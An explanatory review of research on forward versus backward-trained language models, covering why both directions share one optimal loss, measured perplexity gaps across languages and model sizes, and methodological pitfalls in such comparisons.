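# The arrow of time in language models and the uses of backward-trained models

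## What does it mean to train a language model backwards?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Nearly all large ones, including those behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next word from the words before it. A backward language model learns to predict each word from the words after it, so it writes a passage from its last word to its first. In practice, forward models fit text slightly better, although according to probability theory the two directions should fit it equally well. Researchers call such a difference between two otherwise identical models the arrow of time.

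Backward models, which many papers call "reverse language models" (RLMs), also have practical uses. Given a chatbot's response, a backward model can propose what the user may have typed. Pfau (2023, *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models*) trained an early one to find text likely to precede toxic statements. It had 160 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

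### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into units called tokens, which the model works on. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In many of the experiments on this subject, the vocabulary has 50,257 entries. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually appears at that position a little more probable.

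The loss is the score that training is meant to reduce. If the model assigned probability p to the token that occurred, the loss on that token is −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0 for a token with probability 1, 0.69 for probability 1/2, and 4.6 for probability 1/100. The unit is the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the losses over a passage add up to −ln of the probability that the model assigns to the whole passage. Averaged over passages, this total is also the number of nats per passage needed to store them with a compression scheme built on the model's probabilities.

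Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity.

### Why both directions share one optimum

Consider the letters QU. For a forward model the Q is expensive, because Q is a rare letter, and the U after it is almost free. For a backward model the U comes first, at a moderate price, and then the Q is expensive, because many letters can stand before a U. The individual prices differ, but the totals agree, since both products below are the probability of the pair:

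P(Q) · P(U | Q) = P(U) · P(Q | U) = P(QU)

The bar means "given". The chain rule of probability extends this to a text of any length. For tokens x₁ to xₙ, the forward and backward versions are:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(xₙ) · P(xₙ₋₁ | xₙ) · … · P(x₁ | x₂, …, xₙ)

*Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that a sequence has the same probability whatever fixed order its tokens are predicted in. Each conditional probability is the probability of the tokens read so far, including the new one, divided by the probability of the tokens read before it. When these fractions are multiplied, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving only the probability of the complete sequence. For example, all six possible orders of three tokens give the same probability.

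A perfect forward model and a perfect backward model therefore have the same total loss on every passage, not only on average. This is true for any length of context window, the stretch of tokens that a model can take in at once, because a slice of 16 tokens has a joint probability just as a slice of 512 does. A short window leaves out useful context and so raises the lowest loss that any model can reach, but it does so equally in both directions.

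In 1951, Claude Shannon observed in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* that his measure of the uncertainty about the next letter, given the N − 1 letters before it, is the same for reversed English. The measure is the difference between two entropies, where the entropy of a source is the average loss of a perfect model of it. For N = 2, Shannon subtracted the entropy of single letters, 4.14 bits, from the entropy of letter pairs, 7.70 bits, to get 3.56 bits. Reversing English turns every TH into HT but doesn't change the list of frequencies, so both entropies stay the same.

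### The multiplication table, read from both ends

*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) gives a small example that readers can check by hand. The language consists of 81 equally likely equations of the form A × B = CD, where A and B run from 1 to 9 and CD is their product, written as two digits with a leading zero if necessary.

When a perfect forward model predicts 3 × 4 = 12, each factor has nine equally likely values and contributes a loss of ln 9, or about 2.20 nats. The two factors determine the product, so the model predicts it with certainty and it adds no loss.

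A backward model first predicts the final 2. Of the 81 products, 12 end in 2, so this digit has probability 12/81 and a loss of 1.91 nats. Four of those 12 products equal 12 (2 × 6, 6 × 2, 3 × 4 and 4 × 3), so the 1 has probability 4/12 and a loss of 1.10 nats. Each of the four has a different second factor, so the 4 has probability 1/4 and a loss of 1.39 nats. Only the 3 can then complete the equation.

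| Digit in 3 × 4 = 12 | Forward loss (nats, rounded) | Backward loss (nats, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.20 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.91 |
| Total | 4.39 | 4.39 |

Both totals are exactly ln 81 because each sum is one of 81 equally likely ones. The perplexity over the four digits is 3 in either direction. The backward loss is spread over the digits differently for different sums. For 5 × 5 = 25, each digit of the product has a loss of ln 9, and each factor has a loss of zero.

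The equality holds for logarithmic loss but not for other ways of scoring. Suppose each perfect model names the most likely digit at every step. The forward model then gets 2.22 of the four digits right on average and the backward model 1.95, although both contain the same information about the table. A difference in accuracy between the two directions is therefore not evidence by itself that one model has learned the text better.

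Real models are imperfect, and Papadopoulos and colleagues give the formula that shows where a gap can come from. Write P for the true distribution of text and Q for a model's distribution. Then

average loss = H(P) + D(P ‖ Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the text, which is the same for both directions. D(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(P/Q) over texts drawn from P. It is zero when the model's distribution Q matches the true distribution P and positive otherwise. If a backward model has a higher average loss than its forward counterpart, the whole difference comes from the divergence, which means the backward model is further from the true distribution.

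A token is, on average, as uncertain given its left context as given its right context, because both sets of uncertainties sum to H(P) over a passage. *LEDOM* (Yin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained backward models of 2 and 7 billion parameters and found a higher training loss than in matching forward models. It correctly states that both directions have the same optimum, but mistakenly explains the gap by saying that tokens are less uncertain on average given their left context. The backward conditionals may well be harder for a finite network to learn, but this is a claim about networks and needs its own evidence.

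### How to build a backward model

Papadopoulos and colleagues give the forward and backward models the same architecture, training settings and data. They tokenize the text in its normal direction and cut it into slices that fill the context window. For the backward model, they then reverse the order of the tokens in each slice. If each word is one token, "the cheese was the best" becomes "best the was cheese the". The spelling inside each token doesn't change.

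The network is usually a transformer, the standard design for language models, with a causal mask that hides from each position the tokens still to be predicted. It predicts the next token in the reversed sequence, which is the previous token in the original. Papadopoulos and colleagues reverse the tokens in each batch during training, so the forward and backward models also train on the same pieces of text in the same order.

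Each slice needs a start marker, a special token without content that gives the model something to condition on before its first real prediction. For the backward model, the marker goes at the end of the slice, so that reversing the slice puts it first. Without the marker, the forward total lacks the loss on the first token and the backward total lacks the loss on the last one, so the two totals no longer measure the same thing, as Luo and colleagues point out. For 3 × 4 = 12, the totals would be 2.20 nats forwards and 2.48 backwards, even if both models were perfect.

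A user of the finished model also reverses the token order, once in the prompt and again in the output. For example, the sample code for reverse-pythia-160m, a backward model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, starts with the words "but I told him, the cheese was the best". It reverses their tokens, has the model continue the sequence, and reverses the result, which gives a passage that ends with those words.

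### Two things that are not backward models

An ordinary chatbot asked to guess the question behind an answer is still a forward model. It reads the answer and the instruction, then writes a question from first word to last, so its probabilities are for documents in which a question follows an answer. A backward model assigns probabilities to the text that comes before the answer in ordinary documents, where the question usually comes first. The chain rule relates forward and backward models of the same documents, but not models of two different kinds of document. Luo and colleagues make this distinction between logical reversal and token reversal. The logical reversal of 3 × 4 = 12 is 12 = 3 × 4, a new sentence that a forward model can learn in the usual way, whereas the token reversal is 2 1 = 4 × 3.

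Feeding reversed text to a forward model does not make it a backward model. In *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) took Llama2-7B, which had already been trained on normal text, and continued training it on reversed token sequences. Its loss started high and fell within a few steps, but stayed above the loss of a copy that continued on normal text. When they trained models from random parameters instead, the loss followed almost the same curve in both directions. The high initial loss in Llama2-7B therefore came from its earlier forward training, and doesn't measure how predictable reversed text is to a model that has learned from it.

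### Asymmetric text can be equally predictable

How large that shock would be for a perfect forward model has an exact answer, and it comes from physics. Roldán and Parrondo (2012), in *Entropy production and Kullback-Leibler divergence between stationary trajectories of discrete systems*, studied how to tell from a series of measurements whether the process behind it is irreversible. They compare the probability of each sequence with the probability of the same sequence in reverse order:

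D = Σ P(x₁, …, xₘ) · ln [ P(x₁, …, xₘ) / P(xₘ, …, x₁) ]

Dividing by m and letting m grow gives a rate per symbol, the time-reversal divergence. It is zero if the series is statistically the same in both directions. Roldán and Parrondo also write it as the loss per symbol of the true forward distribution on the reversed series minus its loss per symbol on the original series. For language, this rate is the extra loss per token that a perfect forward model would have on reversed text.

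The time-reversal divergence can be large even when a series is equally predictable in both directions. Suppose a source prints the letters A, B and C, moving one step round the cycle A → B → C → A with probability 0.9 and one step the other way with probability 0.1. A perfect forward model has a loss of 0.33 nats per letter. So does a perfect backward model, because the letter before any B was an A nine times out of ten. Yet the divergence is 0.8 · ln 9, or 1.76 nats per letter, so a perfect forward model tested on the reversed series would have a loss of 2.08. For the multiplication table, the divergence is infinite because the reversed string 2 1 = 4 × 3 never occurs in the forward language, but a model trained in either direction can still reach a loss of ln 81.

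Human writing is asymmetric in this sense. In *Two halves of a meaningful text are statistically different*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2020) compared the first and second halves of several hundred relatively short texts. Among other differences, they found that words in the first half are spread less evenly over the text. The differences disappeared when they shuffled the words. They also found that texts compress much better in their natural order. This does not contradict the chain rule, because a practical compression program is an imperfect model and can perform worse in one direction than in the other.

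A forward model that reached the optimum would have learned the complete distribution of text, including the fact that QU is common and UQ is rare, and its high loss on reversed text would reflect that knowledge. *Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) therefore goes too far when it infers, from equal entropy in both directions and a positive time-reversal divergence, that next-token training is blind to direction and may miss the asymmetry of language. The paper also predicts indistinguishable learning curves for the two directions, but its proof reverses the causal mask together with the text, which restores the original forward task. The chain rule guarantees that the two directions have the same lowest loss, but not that training reaches it equally fast, or at all.

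Predicting a random process as well as possible can require more memory in one direction than in the other. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025), a work on information theory, considers the smallest machine that achieves this optimal prediction for each process. The amount of information the machine must store about what it has already read typically differs between the forward and reversed process. A process that needs only a finite machine in one direction may need an infinite one in the other. A network of fixed size could therefore predict text almost optimally forwards but not backwards, even though the text's entropy is the same in both directions.

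## How much better do models predict text forwards than backwards?

Models predict text slightly better forwards than backwards. For English, the backward model's perplexity is 2% to 6% higher than the forward model's in the matched pairs below, whose models have between 405 million and 8 billion parameters. In some other languages the difference reaches 8%.

### A reader guessing letters

In 1951 Shannon compared forward and backward prediction in a human subject, who guessed a text one letter at a time, trying again after each mistake until the letter was right. The subject could see the letters before the missing one when predicting forwards, and the letters after it when predicting backwards. Each direction used a 101-letter sample from the same source.

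Guessing forwards, the subject got 70 letters right on the first guess and needed more than eight guesses for four letters. Guessing backwards, the subject got 66 right on the first guess and needed more than eight for nine. Shannon called the backward task "subjectively much more difficult" but the scores "only slightly poorer".

The test is too small to establish a gap. Even if both directions were equally hard, the scores would differ by four or more correct first guesses about half the time by chance. The test also measures accuracy, which can differ between directions even when both predictors are perfect, as it does for the multiplication table. Still, a large handicap for backward prediction is unlikely, since a person with no practice in reading backwards guessed about two-thirds of the letters correctly on the first try.

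### English and French web text

Papadopoulos and colleagues made the comparison with language models and far more text. They used CC-100, a collection of web pages sorted by language. Its compilers used a model trained on Wikipedia to help filter out poor text. Each language had its own tokenizer. Successive slices of text overlapped by half, so every token appeared at least once with a reasonable amount of context. The researchers measured the loss on about 250,000 slices held out of training.

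Their main model has 405 million parameters and a context window of 256 tokens. It follows the design of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They trained a forward and a backward copy from random parameters on about 27 billion tokens, one pass through the French collection.

In English the forward model finished with a loss of 2.88 nats per token and the backward model with 2.902, which is 0.76% higher. In French the losses were 2.788 and 2.862, a difference of 2.65%. The backward model's perplexity is therefore about 2% higher in English (18.2 against 17.8) and 8% higher in French (17.5 against 16.2).

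After a short initial period, the backward loss settled slightly above the forward loss, and the two curves ran almost parallel until the end of training. The gap persisted even when the training schedule abruptly raised the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters.

A difference of 0.022 nats per token adds up to about 5.6 nats over a full window, so the forward model typically gives an English passage of that length about 270 times the probability that the backward model gives it. For French the factor is above 100 million. These ratios are less dramatic than they look, because any particular passage of 255 tokens has a tiny probability under either model. Compressing English text with the backward model would take an extra 0.03 bits per token.

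The percentages have a different weakness, because they are shares of the total loss, which includes the entropy of the text. No model can remove that entropy, and nobody knows exactly how large it is. The English gap must be more than 0.76% of the loss that a better model could avoid.

### Longer contexts and larger models

A model given only two tokens at a time has to learn only how often each pair occurs, which is equally easy in both directions. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore expected almost no gap for very short contexts. They trained the 405-million-parameter model with windows of 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens, and the percentage gap grew with the window in both English and French. Because a model with a short window needs many more steps to get through the same text, they trained each model until its loss and the gap had levelled off, rather than giving every model the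 same amount of data.

This trend suggests that much of the backward model's disadvantage comes from connections between distant parts of a text. If the gap came only from the order of neighbouring words, such as an adjective before its noun, it would already be there with 16 tokens and would be unlikely to keep growing.

A model needs capacity to use long-range connections in text, so a very small model should show a smaller gap between forward and backward loss. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 4.9 million to 1.6 billion parameters, all with a context window of 256 tokens. The gap was much smaller in the smallest models. In English, the backward model's loss at 4.9 million parameters was 0.33% lower than the forward model's.

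That reversal is hard to interpret because it comes from a single pair of training runs. Runs of the same model end with slightly different losses because they start from different random parameters. To measure this variation, the researchers trained the 405-million-parameter model on Greek four times in each direction. The forward loss was 2.802 ± 0.005 and the backward loss 2.871 ± 0.003, a gap of 2.46% ± 0.18%. If the smallest English models vary as much as the Greek ones, their −0.33% difference is less than twice the uncertainty. The English gap at 405 million parameters is about four times the uncertainty.

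In the same runs, the gap persisted as training continued, and a second pass through the data hardly changed it for the Greek models. Rebuilding the tokenizer from reversed text didn't change the gap's direction in French or Greek.

The gap doesn't require a transformer either. Papadopoulos and colleagues repeated the comparison with GRUs and LSTMs, two older kinds of network that read one token at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. They trained each with one, three and five layers and found the same kind of difference. They concluded that the arrow of time is a property of the data, though all three kinds of model are neural networks and learn by similar methods.

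### Eleven languages

The main experiments covered eight languages from five families, including Greek, Turkish and Indonesian. Papadopoulos and colleagues then added Arabic, Hebrew and Tagalog at reviewers' suggestion. The forward model had the lower loss in all eleven languages, but the gap varied widely. The table gives results for models with 405 million parameters in six of them.

| Language | Forward loss (nats per token) | Backward loss | Gap | Rise in perplexity |
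|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.880 | 2.902 | 0.022 | 2.2% |
| Tagalog | 2.368 | 2.403 | 0.035 | 3.6% |
| Arabic | 3.446 | 3.512 | 0.066 | 6.8% |
| Greek | 2.802 | 2.871 | 0.069 | 7.1% |
| French | 2.788 | 2.862 | 0.074 | 7.7% |
| Hebrew | 3.288 | 3.366 | 0.078 | 8.1% |

The losses are a poor guide to which language is easier to predict, because each language has its own tokenizer and a token may cover more text in one than in another. The amount of training also varied. The Tagalog dataset was so small that the models made seven passes over it, compared with one for Arabic and Hebrew.

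A model receives Arabic and Hebrew tokens in the order a person would speak them, so it makes no difference that these languages are written from right to left. Tagalog sentences normally begin with the verb, as in relatively few languages, so a forward advantage there suggests that the effect doesn't depend on one particular word order.

Nobody has convincingly explained why the size of the gap differs between languages. English and French have similar word order and share many words, yet the French gap is more than three times as large. Papadopoulos and colleagues list this among their open problems.

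In *Arrows of Time for LLMs* (2024), the conference talk on this work, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler reported more than 100 experiments in total and attributed the gap to semantics rather than grammar. The evidence for a semantic origin is indirect. The gap grows with context and model size, but distant parts of a web page are linked by repeated headings, lists and boilerplate as well as by meaning.

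### Why earlier work missed it

Papadopoulos and colleagues mention three earlier comparisons in which forward models did no better than backward ones. Vinyals, Bengio and Kudlur (2016) found that the two directions performed about equally well. Pfau's backward models were slightly more accurate than forward ones. Duchateau, Demuynck and Wambacq (2002) seem to have got better results backwards with trigram models, which predict each word from two of its neighbours.

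The last two are easy to reconcile with the later results. Pfau's figures measure accuracy rather than loss, so they can't show which model was closer to the true distribution. A trigram model covers only three words at a time, and the gap should be close to zero over such a short span. If it uses raw counts, the forward and backward versions give a text the same probability, apart from small effects at the two ends. Any remaining difference must come from how the model treats word combinations it has never seen.

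Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the effect also went unnoticed because much of the work on word order came from machine translation, where researchers scored the quality of the translations instead of comparing losses.

### Models with billions of parameters

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) at Apple have since trained larger pairs of forward and backward models to test whether backward models answer some multiple-choice questions better. Their paper, *Reversal Blessing*, also reports the training losses. Each model was trained on 350 billion tokens of English web text, either from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages, or from DCLM, a broader collection. No text appeared twice, so the training loss should be close to the loss on unseen text.

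| Parameters and data | Forward loss (nats per token) | Backward loss | Gap | Gap as share of forward loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, DCLM | 2.668 | 2.724 | 0.056 | 2.10% |
| 2 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 2.345 | 2.396 | 0.051 | 2.17% |
| 8 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 2.087 | 2.138 | 0.051 | 2.44% |

The backward models' perplexity is 5% to 6% higher. Zhang and colleagues describe their percentages as similar to the earlier ones, but this is true of French, not English. For English the gap is more than twice as large in nats as it was at 405 million parameters. (They also give 405 million as the largest size in the earlier work, which in fact went up to 1.6 billion.)

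The earlier trends would predict a larger gap, because the 2-billion-parameter models have about five times as many parameters as the 405-million one and a window of 2,048 tokens instead of 256. But they also had a different tokenizer, different text and 13 times as much training data, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

The two FineWeb-Edu rows are a cleaner test of model size, and they don't show clear growth in the gap. The gap is 0.051 nats in both rows, even though the 8-billion-parameter model also had a window four times as long. The percentage rises from 2.17% to 2.44% only because the larger model has a lower forward loss. The gap may stop growing at this scale, or a longer window may add little beyond 2,048 tokens, but one pair of models at each size is too little evidence to tell.

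In these rows, going from 2 to 8 billion parameters and using a longer window together lowered the forward loss by 0.258 nats. Predicting backwards instead of forwards raises the loss by about a fifth of that amount.

Yin and colleagues independently found the same ordering in their work on LEDOM. In their published curves, the backward model's loss falls more slowly than the forward model's and levels off at a higher value. They trained models in each direction at both 2 and 7 billion parameters, using the same architecture, tokenizer and training settings. The training data was 435 billion tokens, with 284 billion of general text from DCLM, 102 billion of mathematics and 48 billion of computer code.

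This result matters mainly because another group replicated the finding with a different design. About a third of the training data is mathematics or code, and the loss is for the whole mixture, so we can't tell from it whether the backward model was worse on mathematics, code and other text, or only on some of them.

### One model trained in both directions

Yu and colleagues got results that seem to conflict with these findings. They trained a single 7-billion-parameter model, with the design of Llama2-7B but random starting parameters, on normal and reversed text together. The loss curves for the two directions were nearly identical. They saw the same pattern in German, Korean and Arabic as in English, and concluded that models can learn both directions about equally well.

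The conflict may be smaller than it looks. The paper's loss chart covers a range of more than 6 nats, so a gap of 0.05 would be practically invisible on it. The paper also trained one model in both directions, whereas the other experiments trained a separate model for each, and what the shared model learned from normal text may have helped it with reversed text. The result shows that any gap in this setting is small compared with the total loss, which is also true of the separate models.

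Yu and colleagues then subtracted the model's backward loss from its forward loss on individual texts from SlimPajama, a collection from seven sources that was not the model's training set. The differences formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution around zero, and more than half of the texts were easier to predict backwards. The average can still favour the forward direction if the other texts are easier forwards by a wider margin, or if they are longer and the average is over tokens.

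Relative to forward prediction, backward prediction did better on books and scientific papers than on Wikipedia and general web pages. For example, an article about ladybirds in the garden that develops its subject in connected paragraphs was easier to predict backwards, while a software manual page that repeats the same description several times was easier to predict forwards. Yu and colleagues infer that well-organised writing favours backward prediction and that repetitive, poorly connected text favours forward prediction.

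To test this, they selected a billion tokens of SlimPajama in several ways and continued training the published Llama2-7B on each selection. They measured the effect with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The original model scored 45.3%. Training on the texts that most favoured backward prediction raised this to 46.2%, a random selection lowered it to 43.6%, and the texts that most favoured forward prediction lowered it to 41.4%.

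So the difference between the two losses carries information about a text, but it is less clear that this information is about direction. A high forward loss raises a text's score just as a low backward loss does, and the comparison didn't include selection by high forward loss alone. Selecting the billion tokens with the lowest perplexity gave a result of 43.1%, slightly worse than random selection. Avoiding very predictable text may therefore explain part of the gain.

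The average forward loss stayed fairly level from the beginning of a text to its end, while the backward loss started higher and fell steadily as the model processed more of the text, until it dropped below the forward loss. Two models can thus have nearly equal total losses even when the loss is distributed differently across the text, as in the multiplication table.

### Code, DNA and other sequences

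Most of these measurements concern ordinary writing. In their paper, Papadopoulos and colleagues left the arrow of time in computer code, DNA and image files as an open question, and in the talk they did the same for animal sounds. If the arrow comes from the way people communicate, it might be absent from DNA, or point the other way.

There is weak evidence that code is easier to predict forwards. Yu and colleagues' SlimPajama test included files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and they group these with the repetitive text that favours forward prediction. But their model was trained on general web pages, so much of this code was unlike its training data. Its losses on the code therefore partly measure how well it predicts unfamiliar material, rather than how well a model trained on code would predict it in each direction.

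## Could the measured gap be an artefact of the experiments?

The gap is probably not an artefact, at least for models with several hundred million parameters. Luo and colleagues argue that most earlier experiments had faults that made the forward and backward losses incomparable. But when they trained new models without those faults, the forward models still had lower losses.

### Missing start markers

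Without a start marker, each model's total loss leaves out the first token it reads. Luo and colleagues find this fault in their own earlier study, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), and in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024). They also find a version of it in the comparison by Yu and colleagues.

The effect of the two missing losses depends on how the researchers cut the text. If they cut running text at arbitrary points, the first and last tokens of a slice are equally hard to guess on average, so the missing losses roughly cancel. They don't cancel if each slice is a single sentence, because the last token is usually a full stop, while the first could be any of thousands of words.

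Without a start marker, a model doesn't score the first token it reads, which is the opening word for a forward model and usually the full stop for a backward one. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." into nine tokens. If "He" opens one sentence in 50 and a full stop ends nine in ten, the forward total omits 3.9 nats and the backward total only 0.1. Over the eight remaining tokens, this gives the forward model a spurious advantage of almost 0.5 nats per token, more than 20 times the gap of 0.022 that Papadopoulos and colleagues measured in English. Their experiments used a start marker in both directions, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

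Yu and colleagues left out the first and last tokens of each text when they compared its forward and backward losses. In a long text this changes the loss per token very little, but it could still change which direction has the lower loss when the two are almost equal, as they were for many of the texts.

### Tokenizers built from reversed text

A tokenizer built from reversed text splits words in different places than an ordinary tokenizer does. If the backward model uses the reversed tokenizer and the forward model uses the ordinary one, the same passage may have a different number of tokens for each, so their losses per token are not comparable. Luo and colleagues made this mistake in their 2024 study, and they say Papadopoulos and colleagues made it too.

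The second objection is weak. In their main runs, Papadopoulos and colleagues used one ordinary tokenizer per language for both directions. They built reversed tokenizers only as a control, to check whether ordinary tokenizers favour forward models. They reversed the Greek and French texts letter by letter, built a new tokenizer from each, and trained both a forward and a backward model with it. The comparison is valid because the two models in each pair predicted the same tokens.

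The forward model had the lower loss in both languages, by nearly the same margin as before. In French the new tokenizer made both models slightly worse. Papadopoulos and colleagues didn't repeat this control in English, where the gap is smaller and a slight tokenizer effect would matter more.

### Logical reversal in the arithmetic experiments

Luo and colleagues also object to attempts to explain the gap by training models on arithmetic. They say Zhang and colleagues compared p × q = m with m = p × q, which is a logical reversal, not a token reversal. They are wrong to make the same criticism of Papadopoulos and colleagues.

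The strings in the arithmetic experiments have the form 0019 × 0023 ↔ 73400000, where the right-hand side is the product, 437, with its digits reversed and padded with zeros. Both models trained on the same strings, read from opposite ends, which is a true token reversal. A fault in these experiments would weaken an explanation of the gap, but it wouldn't change the losses on ordinary text.

### The corrected experiment

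Luo and colleagues trained 27 models with the GPT-2 design on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. They used three model sizes and three token orders, and trained each combination from three random starting points. All the models used one tokenizer, built from text in its normal order, and trained on the same slices of text in the same sequence. Each slice began with a start marker and filled the 1,024-token window.

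They trained models on a scrambled order as well as the forward and backward orders, rearranging the positions in every slice in the same way. In theory, the lowest possible perplexity is the same for all three orders.

They then compared perplexities on 9,413 slices held out of training. Slices that were hard to predict forwards were also hard to predict backwards, with a correlation of 0.995 at all three sizes. But the forward models had lower perplexity on average, and the scrambled models did far worse than either.

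The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, which here is the average difference between two models divided by the standard deviation of that difference across slices. The third column compares forward models that differ only in their random starting point.

| Parameters | Forward and backward | Two forward models | Forward and scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 0.19 | 0.31 | 2.38 |
| 355 million | 0.42 | 0.04 | 2.06 |
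| 774 million | 0.67 | 0.14 | 2.15 |

Cohen's d measures how consistent a difference is across slices, not its size in nats. If the differences follow a bell curve, the forward model beats the backward model on about 58% of slices at the smallest model size, 66% at the middle size and 75% at the largest, and it beats the scrambled model on at least 98% at every size. The rise in d overstates how fast the gap grows, since Luo and colleagues describe the difference in perplexity as widening only slightly.

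At 124 million parameters, two forward models with different starting points differ more than a forward and a backward model do. The result at that size is therefore weak evidence for an arrow of time, even though Luo and colleagues report it as highly significant (p < 0.001). Their test treats the slices as the sample, and pairs of forward models also differ significantly under it, so it can show that two particular models differ but not that the direction of training caused the difference.

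The larger models give much better evidence. At 355 million parameters, the gap between directions is about 11 times the difference between two forward models, and at 774 million it is nearly five times. But each direction still has only three runs, all on text from one field of science.

These results also help explain why Yu and colleagues found that the better direction varies from text to text. Even at 774 million parameters, the backward model probably does better on about a quarter of the slices, although all the text is scientific and every slice has a start marker. This variation is compatible with a forward advantage on average.

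### Could chance explain the earlier results?

Papadopoulos and colleagues repeated their runs only in Greek, so their other results could in principle owe something to chance.

The agreement between languages is stronger evidence than any single run. If each result were random, the forward model would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of doing better in all eleven languages. That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the runs could still share a fault. The experiment by Luo and colleagues makes a shared fault less likely, because it used different text, a different window and different training settings.

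### Reversed sentences as "impossible languages"

Noam Chomsky and others have argued that language models can teach us nothing about human language, because they learn languages impossible for humans as easily as real ones. To test whether models learn both equally easily, Kallini and colleagues ran a similar comparison, training small GPT-2 models on altered versions of BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words, roughly the amount of language available to a child.

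In one version, they reversed the tokens within each sentence and inserted a special token at a random position. The unreversed text used for comparison had the special token in the same place. Over five runs, the models trained on normal sentences had lower perplexity than those trained on reversed ones. But the reversed sentences were much easier to learn than most of the shuffled versions. Reversal keeps neighbouring words together, while shuffling can separate words that help to predict each other.

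Kallini and colleagues found that their main results held when they removed positional encodings, which mark each token's position. The ranking of the languages also stayed the same when they changed the warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises.

Neither check addresses the missing start marker. The sentences average only about ten words, and the researchers weighted every test sentence equally, regardless of length. The missing marker could therefore explain the whole difference between normal and reversed sentences.

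Tests in other languages have given conflicting results. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on matching texts in 12 languages, with about 10 million words in the English version and three runs per condition. In all 12 languages, normal sentences had lower average perplexity than reversed ones at every point measured.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, tested nine languages and did not find this pattern. In seven of them, models did no better on normal sentences than on reversed ones. When shuffles and other alterations are included, models did better on the normal version in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what would be expected by chance.

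Even the result for English depends on the set-up. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) tested reversed sentences in four languages and found that only Italian was easier to learn in reverse. In the experiment later that year, English was easier in reverse too.

Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that their technical choices could have affected the results. They split text at spaces instead of using the usual subword tokenizers, and they trained without a warm-up. They also averaged the difference in perplexity over all of training, so a model that learned faster at first could score well without having lower perplexity at the end. They report about 81 hours of computing time, at roughly an hour per experiment, which matches one run for each of their 81 datasets.

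They also shuffled the sentences in their data, which removed the connections that seem to matter most, because a model could then learn almost nothing about one sentence from those around it. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the gap shrinks as the context gets shorter, so they would expect little difference here. When the difference is that small, the tokenizer or the random starting point could determine which direction does better.

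An unusually large difference is also suspect. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) found that small GPT-2 models had losses up to 2.25 times as high on reversed sentences as on normal ones, while LSTMs showed hardly any difference. They trained one model per condition and warn against drawing statistical conclusions. In the experiments on long text, the backward loss was at most about 3% higher, so most of the difference in the GPT-2 models probably comes from the set-up or from incomplete training.

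### What a clean comparison needs

Researchers should tokenize long slices of connected text and then reverse each slice as a whole. The forward and backward models both need a start marker, the same tokens and the same training data in the same order. Each direction also needs several runs. Luo and colleagues met all these conditions. Papadopoulos and colleagues met them too, except that they did several runs only for Greek. Forward models had the advantage in both sets of experiments.

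Both groups trained forward and backward models with identical settings, and neither reports tuning them separately for each direction. The best learning rate may differ between the two, and researchers developed the standard settings on forward models. Using shared settings is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the gap appears in three kinds of network and under different training schedules. It could matter more in English, where Papadopoulos and colleagues found only a small gap. Repeating the English runs with the best learning rate for each direction would show how much of that gap remains.

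## Can computational difficulty explain the gap?

Researchers have built artificial languages in which computational difficulty makes a backward model worse than a forward one, but nobody has shown that it causes the gap in ordinary text.

Predicting a text in one direction can take far more work than predicting it in the other, even when both directions carry the same information. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8633 takes a minute with pencil and paper. Finding the factors of 8633 takes much longer, even though only one pair of primes has that product. Both tasks would be equally easy for a predictor with unlimited computing power, but a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token.

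Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a backward model can fall short. Either no setting of its parameters would produce the right probabilities, or a good setting exists but training fails to find it. Only a larger or different network will help with the first problem, while more data or a better training method may be enough to fix the second.

### Primes and their products

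To show the effect in an extreme form, Papadopoulos and colleagues made a dataset in which each line gives two primes below 100,000, the smaller one first, and then their product. They reversed the product's digits, which makes multiplication easier for a forward model. They sampled 100 million lines and trained a 405-million-parameter model in each direction.

The 9,592 primes below 100,000 make about 46 million pairs. The lowest possible loss in either direction is the logarithm of the number of pairs, 17.64 nats per line. A perfect forward model has all of this loss on the primes p and q, and a perfect backward model has it all on the product.

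| Part of the line | Perfect forward model | Trained forward model | Perfect backward model | Trained backward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller prime, p | 8.98 | 8.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Larger prime, q | 8.67 | 8.67 | 0 | 8.41 |
| Product | 0 | 4.55 | 17.64 | 21.56 |
| Total (nats, rounded) | 17.64 | 22.20 | 17.64 | 29.99 |

(The paper's text gives the backward total as 30.2, but its table entries add up to 29.99.)

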